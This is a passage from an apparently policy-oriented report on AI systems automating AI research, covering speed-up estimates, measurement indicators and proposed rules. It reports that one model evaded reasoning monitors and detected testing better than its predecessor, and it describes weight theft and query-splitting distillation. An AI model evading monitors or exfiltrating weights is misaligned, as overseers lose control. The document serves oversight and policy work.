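The one-year results depend heavily on the initial speed-up. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to software, so without new chips, software has to improve six times as fast as before to produce three years of progress in one. Given the range for the initial speed-up, there is a 60% chance that it exceeds sixfold and a 17% chance that it exceeds the 20-fold needed for ten years of progress. The simulation's results are 57% and 18%, so assuming that progress kept its starting speed for a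 year would give almost the same answers. The feedback loop matters more for the four-month results. Three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast, and the initial speed-up has only a 21% chance of being that high.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is mostly opinion, and nobody has observed a laboratory working with 900 times its normal research labour. In one survey, five AI researchers guessed that automation on this scale would speed up AI progress 2- to 20-fold, and their average implies about a tenfold speed-up for software. Other methods gave estimates of 15-, 21- and 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements.

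Some of their other assumptions also favour speed. They assume the company never pauses to check its models for safety or to let people understand the results, and that labour can partly make up for scarce experiment compute, as in the formula with ρ equal to 0. But they also assume the company gets no new chips, which would be unusual. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. Their broader conclusion, that a year of progress three times as fast is plausible, seems reasonable if full automation happens at all.

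### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Full automation has not happened, so a government also needs to know how strong the software loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would keep speeding up, even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing, provided the product of three numbers exceeded 1.

Whether AI progress accelerates depends on three numbers. The first is the return on research, estimated by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. Software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1 (ln 3 / ln 3). The second is how much capability rises with effective compute, which is about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capability index for each 2.7-fold increase. The third is how much each extra point raises research productivity. Nobody has measured this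 well, but it would have to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, for progress to accelerate.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual productivity gain by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported in 2026 that AI had made them about four times as productive. If all of that gain came during this period, productivity rose by a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 9%, for each point. The loop would then be too weak to sustain itself, especially since the fourfold figure is probably too high.

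If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, Ho's best guess with post-training included, the return on research would be ln 10 / ln 3, or 2.1, and the required gain would fall to about 7% a point. On Anthropic's figure, the loop would then already be self-sustaining. But technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of only 1.4- to 2-fold, and even a twofold gain is worth about 4% a point, below either threshold. Officials therefore can't tell from this calculation whether the threshold is years away or has already been passed. The 9% is also an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising.

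Cunningham and colleagues' result is compatible with Forethought's because they assess laboratories where people still direct the work, while Davidson and Houlden simulate one without human researchers. AI can also speed up research substantially before AI progress becomes self-sustaining. In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with excellent prediction records).

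Outsiders might miss even a large acceleration if it were narrow. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI systems become much better at optimising algorithms, a task whose results they can check automatically, but improve little at most paid work. Software efficiency would then improve faster while company revenues and economic growth hardly changed.

### What to measure inside a company

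*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Almost all the evidence comes from patchy information that companies release voluntarily. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators to improve on this. Some track how much research AI does and how fast AI improves, while others track whether people can still supervise the work.

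| Indicator | What it would detect |
|---|---|
| 1. AI scores on research tasks | Whether AI could take over research, before it does |
| 2. Trials of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results |
| 3. Tests in which an AI system tries to sabotage research on instruction | Whether the company's safeguards would catch it |
| 4. Tests for deception, cheating and similar behaviour | Whether AI systems need closer supervision |
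| 5. Yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed result | Software progress itself |
| 6. Staff surveys on AI use and productivity | Which research speeds up, and whether safety work keeps pace |
| 7. Surveys on the role of AI in major decisions | Whether AI influences what the company trains or releases |
| 8. How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking it |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work, by level of review | Errors that reviewers miss |
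| 10. Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A growing need for supervision |
| 11. Number of researchers and the spread of their performance | Replacement of staff, or a few people achieving far more with AI |
| 12. Division of compute among research activities | A shift towards internal inference |
| 13. Compute as a share of research spending | Machines replacing labour |
| 14. Lists of what AI may do without approval | How much independence the company has given it |

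The indicators are more useful together than separately. If compute shifts to internal inference (12) while the compute needed for a fixed result falls no faster than before (5), the company is using more AI to do research without getting faster software progress. If AI takes part in more major decisions (7) while defects in its work increase (9), the company is relying on it too much.

Companies could report headcount, the division of compute and the capital share fairly easily because they already track them. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some of the more sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. But totals can hide an acceleration at a single company, which is a serious drawback for early warning. If one of five equally large companies triples its pace and the others stay the same, the average rises by only 40%, and nobody outside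 the agency collecting the figures can see which company is responsible.

Benchmark scores give the earliest warning, but they stop being informative once models score near the maximum. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI systems went from reproducing about 20% of the research results in one benchmark to nearly all of them in fifteen months. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that outsiders need evidence from inside companies to judge this.

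### What Anthropic's index measures

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of that kind, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "collaborates", AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At the fifth, "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting figure at 1% in March. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

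*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

Having Claude grade its own part in the research is an obvious weakness, though human experts could check a sample of the grades. A subtler problem is that the index counts tasks that pass a threshold. If Claude could already do most of the work on many tasks in February but needed slightly too much direction, a small improvement would have moved all of them into the "leads" category. A rise from 1% to 26% therefore does not necessarily mean that Claude contributes 26 times as much.

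The index also does not measure speed. Suppose the percentages refer to working time. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If Claude also halved the time for the 64% it collaborates on, research would go 2.4 times as fast. The published index is compatible with both speeds, and a government would probably respond to them very differently.

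Direct estimates of the pace of AI progress conflict. Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its rate of progress, but METR's review put the rate at about twice what it was a year earlier. Fist and Khan note that the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks, suggests a steeper trend for the company's recent models. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's industry-wide index of released models showed no recent speed-up, but such an index could easily miss a change at one company.

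Requiring a doubling in the pace of AI progress to be sustained delays the warning. A company that waits six months to see whether the faster pace lasts will by then have made as much progress as it used to make in a year.

Anthropic has also relied on staff surveys to argue that the risk from automated research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of the company's February 2026 risk report, cites research showing that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It also criticises the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that progress accelerates substantially before full automation. This matters for warning time because a company that watches only for full automation could report low risk while its pace of progress doubles or triples.

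### What OpenAI's figures measure

OpenAI has published more about daily use, reporting 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June 2026, its research agents together worked fewer hours than its researchers. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Other figures in the same release are closer to research output. In August, experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since OpenAI began tracking them in January 2025, although the company also had much more compute by then. Agents succeeded at more of the tasks researchers gave them. Another AI system judged success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels, apparently because agents were solving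 the problems.

High-level planning still made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. A rapid rise in that share would be a more worrying sign than another increase in agent hours, because people currently choose which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks, and it doubts that overall progress will rise as fast as its usage.

In July OpenAI also announced that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%, but it could now be, say, 5% or 50%. An official trying to judge how much research labour the company gets from its chips would need to know the current share as well as its growth.

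### What nobody reports

Sarma and colleagues add a third reporting gap, which is how much of the improvement in models comes from ideas that AI generated. The two already mentioned are the share of research that is automated and the compute used for experiments that AI directs. The September releases partly fill the gap on automated research for two companies, but outsiders cannot compare the measures because Anthropic grades tasks by independence and OpenAI counts hours.

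Anthropic published the share of its AI-driven research compute that goes to safety, but not the total amount of that compute. Without the total, outsiders can't tell whether AI directs a few small experiments or most of the company's research.

Tracing improvements to AI-generated ideas would be the most informative of the three, because it measures results rather than activity. A company could record who proposed each change to its main training recipe and how much the change helped. Staff would sometimes disagree about who deserves credit, since a person may suggest a direction and an AI agent may find the method, but even a rough record would show whether AI was finding new algorithms or mostly fixing code. Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

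### Early signals and false alarms

| Signal | When it appears | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Chip orders, power contracts, construction | Months to years before new chips start work | Unaffected by better use of existing chips |
| AI scores on research tasks | Before companies automate the work | Success on tests may not carry over to real research |
| Wider permissions for AI; compute moving to internal inference | While companies hand over the work | Agents may do routine or wasteful tasks |
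| Less compute needed for a fixed result, measured internally | Soon after better methods work | One-off gains |
| Scores of released models | Weeks to months after internal use begins | Hidden models may be far ahead |
| Revenue and economic growth | Later still | May never reflect a narrow acceleration |

The internal efficiency measure is probably the best single signal, since it measures the pace of progress directly and does not depend on a release, but it can still produce false alarms. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of a process and then has little left to improve there. Suppose two steps each use half the compute in a training run, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls from 100 units to 55, a 1.8-fold gain that might take only a few weeks. But even if that step used no compute at all, the total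 gain could not exceed twofold. An agency that extrapolated from those weeks would wrongly predict an explosion.

Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If an agency checks one indicator at five companies every quarter, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will get about one false alarm a year. If it acts only when two such indicators agree, and their errors are independent, it will get about one every 20 years. Waiting a second quarter for confirmation would also reduce false alarms, but if progress had tripled, AI would advance during the wait by as much as it used to in nine months.

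A false alarm could do harm. Fist and Khan warn that public pressure may push politicians into badly designed measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also hold back useful applications. They recommend preparing measures that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small, and deciding beforehand which research activities would justify a slowdown.

The more harm an action would do if officials were wrong, the more evidence they should wait for. A jump in one company's internal inference is enough reason to ask for its records, because the request does little harm if the jump has an innocent explanation. Before restricting research, officials should also have at least one sign of faster software progress, preferably one that the company did not measure itself.

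## Which rules can slow or supervise automated AI research inside a company?

Even with good evidence of an acceleration, officials still need a rule they can apply to the developer, which may already own all the chips it needs. Some rules work as long as officials know which company to regulate, while others work only if the company is honest or outsiders can see its work. Officials can usually identify the company easily at the frontier, where only a few developers have enough chips, but a small group with a copied model would escape most of the rules in the table.

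| Measure | Trigger | What the company must do | Who checks | On breach | Depends mainly on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use (California, New York) | 10²⁶ operations; $500 million in revenue for the main duties | Assess and disclose catastrophic risks | State officials, on paper | Fines, up to $1 million per violation in California | Honesty |
| EU code of practice | Signing the code; a model above 10²⁵ FLOP on the EU market | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report to the AI Office | AI Office | Fines under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover | Honesty, with some outside access |
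| Risk assessment before internal use (proposed) | Start of training or internal use | Assess alignment, monitoring and security | Agency or licensed testers | Agency could block the work | Outside access |
| Embedded evaluators (voluntary so far) | The company's consent | Give outsiders access like an employee's | The evaluators | Bad publicity | Outside access |
| Company thresholds | The company's own finding about a model | Add safeguards or stop | Mostly the company | Fine in California for breaking a published framework | Honesty |
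| Whistleblower protection | An employee sees a danger or violation | Offer a reporting channel, not retaliate | Staff, then officials | The employee can sue | Outside access, through staff |
| Liability | Harm to someone | Pay if it failed to take reasonable care | Courts | Damages | Knowing the company |
| Waiting period (proposed) | A much more capable new model | Keep it off capabilities research for 60–90 days | Not settled | Not settled | Honesty, unless outsiders can read the logs |
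| Shift of resources (proposed) | Automated research passes a danger threshold | Move resources to safer work | Not settled | Loss of incentives | Honesty and outside access |

### What companies must report

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover catastrophic risks from a developer's internal use of its models. Under SB 53, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of these risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The law defines catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, so a company whose research had become three times as fast could truthfully report that it saw no such risk, and would not have to mention the speedup.

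California's maximum fine of $1 million is also small for such companies. At OpenAI's list prices, 143 of its heaviest internal users, at $7,000 each, would use that much inference in a day.

The EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories agree to assess dangers such as loss of control throughout a model's life. However, the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market. Its recitals exclude models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a model it keeps for its own research is exempt.

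According to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, two bills introduced in Congress in the summer of 2026 would add federal reporting requirements. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have to publish how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to use a model internally. The developer would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

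The proposed AI Incident Reporting Act includes a clause on internal models that have shown, "when unprompted", that they can materially speed up AI research. A company that instructed its agents to do research could argue that the clause does not apply. If the current Congress does not pass these bills by early January 2027, they lapse and the next Congress has to start again.

### Audits before standards

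Illinois will require audits from 2028, but California and New York have no routine way to check that a company follows its own safety plan. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thinks this gap is more serious than the lack of safety standards. In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, he opposes such standards for now because he doubts that officials could design any that improve on current practice. He also expects advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and what they should aim for.

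Ball compares today's disclosures to company accounts in a country without auditors. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model it said had helped build itself, people argued online about whether the company had followed its safety policy, and nobody had the authority to settle the matter. Ball proposes private auditors under public supervision, like those who check financial accounts. He estimates that listed companies pay less than 0.1% of revenue for a financial audit, though the figure comes from an AI system's analysis and a quick search.

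Audits would make companies report more honestly without requiring officials to know the best safety practice. But an auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, so a company that promised little would pass easily. Waiting for better standards is riskier if the warning time is 18 days, as in the earlier example of a tenfold speed-up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also favoured transparency while the dangers were vague. By June 2026 he thought they were clear enough to justify binding rules, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside tests for four dangers, including automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

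Anthropic's accompanying framework would cover developers that train a model above 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei outlined five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block either step. Assessing models this early matters for software-led acceleration, because a model tested only at release may already have done months of research.

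Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, supports these assessments but doubts that a law could define them in a way companies could not game. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 and kept a separate one of its own. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants the government to have the power to block models, but expects constant disputes over its use. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the science of risk assessment is too immature for officials to avoid contested judgement calls.

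### Embedded evaluators

Evaluators who work inside a company can see things that a written assessment leaves out. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's. The team would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

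METR's work inside Anthropic from August to October shows what such access can produce. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post highly critical of Anthropic. No state law requires a company to report such a figure. Because of Anthropic's redactions, the public has to trust METR's account, but that is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

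According to Mowshowitz, the companies have not given evaluators access to everything an employee would see, partly to protect their intellectual property. This restriction is serious for software-led acceleration because new algorithms are the secrets a company most wants to protect.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. However, a bank supervisor represents a state that can penalise the bank, while an evaluator who is there by invitation depends on the company's goodwill and can do little more than publish a complaint or leave. A law could narrow this difference by letting an agency choose the evaluators, entitling them to see research logs, and requiring them to report directly to the agency.

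### Thresholds that companies set themselves

Some companies have promised to add safeguards when their models become good enough at AI research. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career research engineer would. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, or when it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains this for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. A halt triggered by the pace of progress might come too late, because the acceleration would already have lasted for months.

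GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI classified as High in November 2026, was the first model it had released at that level. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's safety report, describes more monitoring and alignment checks but no limit on the pace of research. The safety report also shows how such safeguards can weaken as models improve. In some tests, Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

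Companies sometimes stop work voluntarily. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable systems in the autumn and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The pause followed security incidents, which are much harder to overlook than a gradual increase in research speed.

SB 53 gives company thresholds some legal force, because California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. But the developer can still change the framework if it publishes its reasons, and the risk of a fine gives it an incentive to promise as little as possible.

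### Staff and courts

Employees are well placed to notice if a company mislabels its research or ignores its own threshold. SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger or a violation of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Most engineers who run research agents would not qualify. Fist and colleagues recommend that Congress pass whistleblower protections too.

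Automation makes whistleblowing less reliable in two ways. If one person supervises a hundred agents, fewer people see the details of the work. An employee might also notice that research has sped up dramatically but have no violation to report, because faster research is not illegal.

Liability works through the courts after someone has been harmed. Amodei wants to keep existing liability rules, under which a company pays if it failed to take reasonable care, and he does not want compliance with an AI law to serve as a defence. He also thinks liability alone cannot ensure safety.

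In automated research, the prospect of paying damages seems to give a company a reason to prevent moderate accidents, such as its agents breaking into another firm's computers. But nobody can sue a laboratory for improving its algorithms too fast, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than everything it owns.

### How much a waiting period would slow research

Many people in Washington and San Francisco favour "pacing" AI, but Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what this means in practice. Amodei's fourth principle is unusually specific. A company that trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*,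 the model could still do safety work during the wait.

Amodei wants to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding, but would still let companies use it in ordinary research. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days for models that advance the frontier. Safety work is exempt, and the company calls the wait an experiment.

The effect depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. If a generation takes G days and has to wait W days before it can help to build the next, then

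pace = G / (G + W)

where 100% is the pace without a wait. A 90-day wait cuts the pace to 40% if each generation takes 60 days, since 60 / 150 = 0.4, but only to 67% if each takes 180.

This formula gives an upper bound on the slowdown, because it assumes that research stops during the wait. In practice, the company's older models would keep working. If they did research at a fraction s of the new model's speed, the wait would delay research by only (1 − s) × W days per generation. The last column in the table assumes, for illustration, that s is 0.8.

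| Days per generation | Wait | Pace if research stops | Pace if older models work at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 14 days | 81% | 96% |
| 60 | 60 days | 50% | 83% |
| 60 | 90 days | 40% | 77% |
| 180 | 14 days | 93% | 98% |
| 180 | 60 days | 75% | 94% |
| 180 | 90 days | 67% | 91% |

If research stopped during a 90-day wait, the wait would limit a company to four generations a year, however fast its AI systems worked. But the company can continue its research with older models, which removes the limit. This may work best during a rapid acceleration, when new generations arrive so often that each is only slightly better than the last.

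Delays are also modest in detailed simulations. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and he assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement, however small.

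Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, looked further ahead, to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, the 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. Lifland used the same model, so the two sets of results are not independent evidence.

In September Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain an extra year or two for safety research. In Gould and Bostock's results, each day of waiting produced 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 days under the 60-day rule, because the wait recurs with each new model. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days for each model.

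### What the wait would need to work

A legally required waiting period would need a precise starting point. OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions, so a waiting period that started only at the end of training would miss some of a model's most useful work. A company could also improve its models in many small steps, none of which counted as "significantly greater". It could also use the new model to write training data for the next one and describe this as safety work.

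*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic checks its 14-day rule or sees a log of which jobs used the new model. Embedded evaluators could solve this by comparing the log with records from the software that assigns jobs to chips, then reading a sample of the jobs classified as safety work. It is easier to check which model did a job than whether the job made AI more capable, so a wait with no exemption for safety work would be simpler to enforce. But it would stop the company from using its best model to make AI safer during the wait.

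The wait may be more valuable for the inspections it allows than for the delay itself. Evaluators would have 60 to 90 days to examine a model before it began helping to design its successor, and 14 days is short for such an examination. An agency could extend the wait if the evaluators found a problem.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security problems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The rest of the company's research continued, so Lifland's model suggests the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The security work may therefore matter more than the delay.

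### Moving resources to safer work

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a different plan in August 2026. Fist and colleagues would start by asking companies to publish more about how AI advances, how well it automates research tasks, and how far they have automated their own work. They would legally require disclosure only for matters related to risk, such as safety incidents and how a company manages automated research.

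The government would also set a threshold beyond which automated research was likely to pose severe risks. If a company passed it, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Fist and colleagues are not certain that slowing down would do more good than harm.

Such a shift could have a larger effect than a waiting period. If a company halved both the AI labour and the experiment compute it devoted to capabilities research, the pace of software progress in Forethought's production function would also halve, whatever the value of ρ. Older models could not make up the difference, because the chips that run them would be doing other work.

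The weak point is the boundary between risky and safe research. An agency would have to stop the company from moving freed chips to other risky work, much as OpenAI moved chips to other models in August. To do that, it would need access to the company's job records and someone able to judge which projects are risky.

Amodei's fifth principle also relies on thresholds, but these measure capability. An agency would block the training or deployment of models that became more capable without matching improvements in safety. He prefers this to a cap on research compute, while Lifland prefers the cap. A cap would slow even a company whose safety work was excellent, but officials could enforce it without first deciding how safe a model was.

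### The case for a ban

People who want to slow AI disagree about how much. Ball signed an open letter that called for pacing, but *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes him as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then seek an international agreement. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, which a waiting period of a few months could not provide.

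The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go furthest. It would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). In the same article, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objects that nothing in Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically.

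The simulations support Yoon's criticism of the waiting period, at least for the lengths Amodei suggests. A pause would also spare officials from having to decide which models are safe. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue that nobody can do this reliably, and that approving models one by one would let companies continue dangerous work with official backing.

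A ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell before training whether a model will surpass human abilities. The ban might therefore apply only once the model existed. The temporary pause would avoid this by stopping development earlier. But a company could still look for better algorithms in small experiments during it, so inspectors would need at least as much access as they would to enforce a slowdown.

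Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz asks whether he would still object if every relevant country joined. If so, the disagreement is about how dangerous AI is, and better enforcement would not resolve it.

### Who would gain from the rules

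Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. In October 2026 the press obtained a bill Anthropic had drafted. Under it, only the Commerce Department could have asked a court to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

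Anthropic said it would revise the part about state law, and Amodei now wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. His November proposal had no bill text or sponsor when he published it. Once a strong bill exists, Anthropic's support or lack of support for it will be better evidence of the company's intentions than either document.

Rules can also protect established companies from competition. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion on the stock market, can easily afford testing, evaluators and delays, while a newcomer trying to reach the frontier would face the same costs with far less money. This is a good argument for publicly funding tests or exempting small developers.

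It applies less to the waiting period. If only models that advanced the frontier had to wait, the rule would slow the leader and give the companies behind it time to catch up. A legal wait would also remove a disadvantage careful companies now have, because Anthropic's voluntary rule does not bind its competitors.

### Losing ground to China

American rules would not bind Chinese developers. If the 60-day wait delayed American progress by 126 days and China kept its current pace, an American lead of six to seven months would shrink by roughly two-thirds.

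But if American AI research slowed, Chinese progress would probably slow too, because Chinese developers learn from American models, methods and published ideas. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without these. It concludes that limits on American research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

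Cutting compute may also set a developer back less than it seems. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a developer that halves the compute for a training run loses about three months of progress (ln 2 / ln 15 of a year), although smaller research budgets would also slow its software progress.

A waiting period could make the problem worse if it only barred a company from using a new model for its own research. If the company released the model to the public during that period, a Chinese competitor could use it for AI research first. To prevent this, the company would have to withhold the model from general release for the same 60 to 90 days, or at least stop foreign developers from using it for AI research.

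## Can the spread of algorithms and model weights be controlled?

A rule that keeps a new model away from foreign developers for 60 to 90 days works only if they cannot get the model, or the methods behind it, some other way. This matters most under software-led acceleration, because a rival can then copy what gives the leader its advantage. If the advantage came from chips, a rival that copied the leader's software would still lack the chips.

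In the earlier example, a rival with a fifth of the leader's chips fell 25-fold behind in effective compute. Obtaining the leader's methods would cut that gap to fivefold. To gain as much from hardware, the rival would need five times as many chips, which would take about 21 months at a growth rate of 2.5-fold a year.

A rival that steals the leader's model weights can immediately run as many of the leader's AI researchers as its own chips allow, though it still has to work out how to build their successors. If it gets the method for building the models instead, it can make its own, but it has to train one before it benefits.

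| Channel | What the rival gains | Main defence | What limits the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | A working copy of one model | Limits on outgoing data and on who has access | The rival trains or downloads an equally good model |
| Leaked ideas | A method for all its later models | Few people who know the whole recipe | Staff move or talk; rivals find the method themselves |
| Distillation | Part of a model's ability | Withholding the model; watching for bulk queries | The company releases the model |
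| Open publication | Whatever the developer releases | Review before publication | Someone else publishes it |

ChinaTalk's estimate of how far Chinese developers would trail without American models, methods and published ideas is about six or seven months longer than their recent lag. That difference is a rough guide to the possible delay, though real controls would achieve less. But each month of delay would matter more during an acceleration. If the leader progressed three times as fast, a secret kept for six months would protect what used to be 18 months of progress.

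### Theft of weights

Over a one-gigabit connection, a thief could copy a terabyte of weights, about the size of the largest open models, in a little over two hours. But if a company let only one gigabyte of unexplained data leave its servers each day, the same theft would take 1,000 days, and the model would be obsolete long before it finished. Compression weakens this defence, since weights compressed to a quarter of their size would take only 250 days to steal. Barnett cites research on using aggressive compression to steal weights, and warns that attackers might also recover weights from the physical signals that chips give off.

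An upload limit cannot stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, so companies also have to restrict who can access them. AI agents make this harder because any agent that can read the weights and send data outside could leak them, and a company may run tens of thousands of agents. Punishing a thief under criminal law does not retrieve the stolen copy.

### Leaks of ideas

An algorithmic idea may fit in a few sentences, so limits on outgoing data don't protect it. A rival may gain a lot just from hearing that an idea works. Scher cites practitioners who say that many methods succeed in small experiments and then fail in large ones. A rival that learns which method worked at large scale can skip the expensive tests, which helps developers short of chips the most.

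Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. When they change jobs, they take what they learned with them. A company can divide its recipe so that few employees know all of it, and it can sue a former employee who takes trade secrets. Neither measure is likely to keep the recipe secret for years, and a lawsuit has little force against a developer in a country that won't enforce the judgment.

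Automation could make ideas easier to keep secret. If AI agents find a method and run the experiments, perhaps only a dozen people would need to understand it, whereas hundreds might have needed to before. But automation could also make secrecy less useful, because a rival's agents could test many guesses about what the leader had found.

### Distillation

A rival needs only ordinary access to a model to distill it, because distillation means training its own model on the first model's answers. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories distill its models, according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 order.

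Companies can look for customers who send suspiciously many queries, but a careful rival can blend in with ordinary users by spreading its queries across many accounts. A million answers collected through 1,000 accounts over 30 days comes to about 33 a day per account. Companies can also hide a model's written reasoning or check customers' identities, which makes copying the model from its answers slower and more expensive. Only withholding the model prevents this copying entirely, but the company then loses the revenue.

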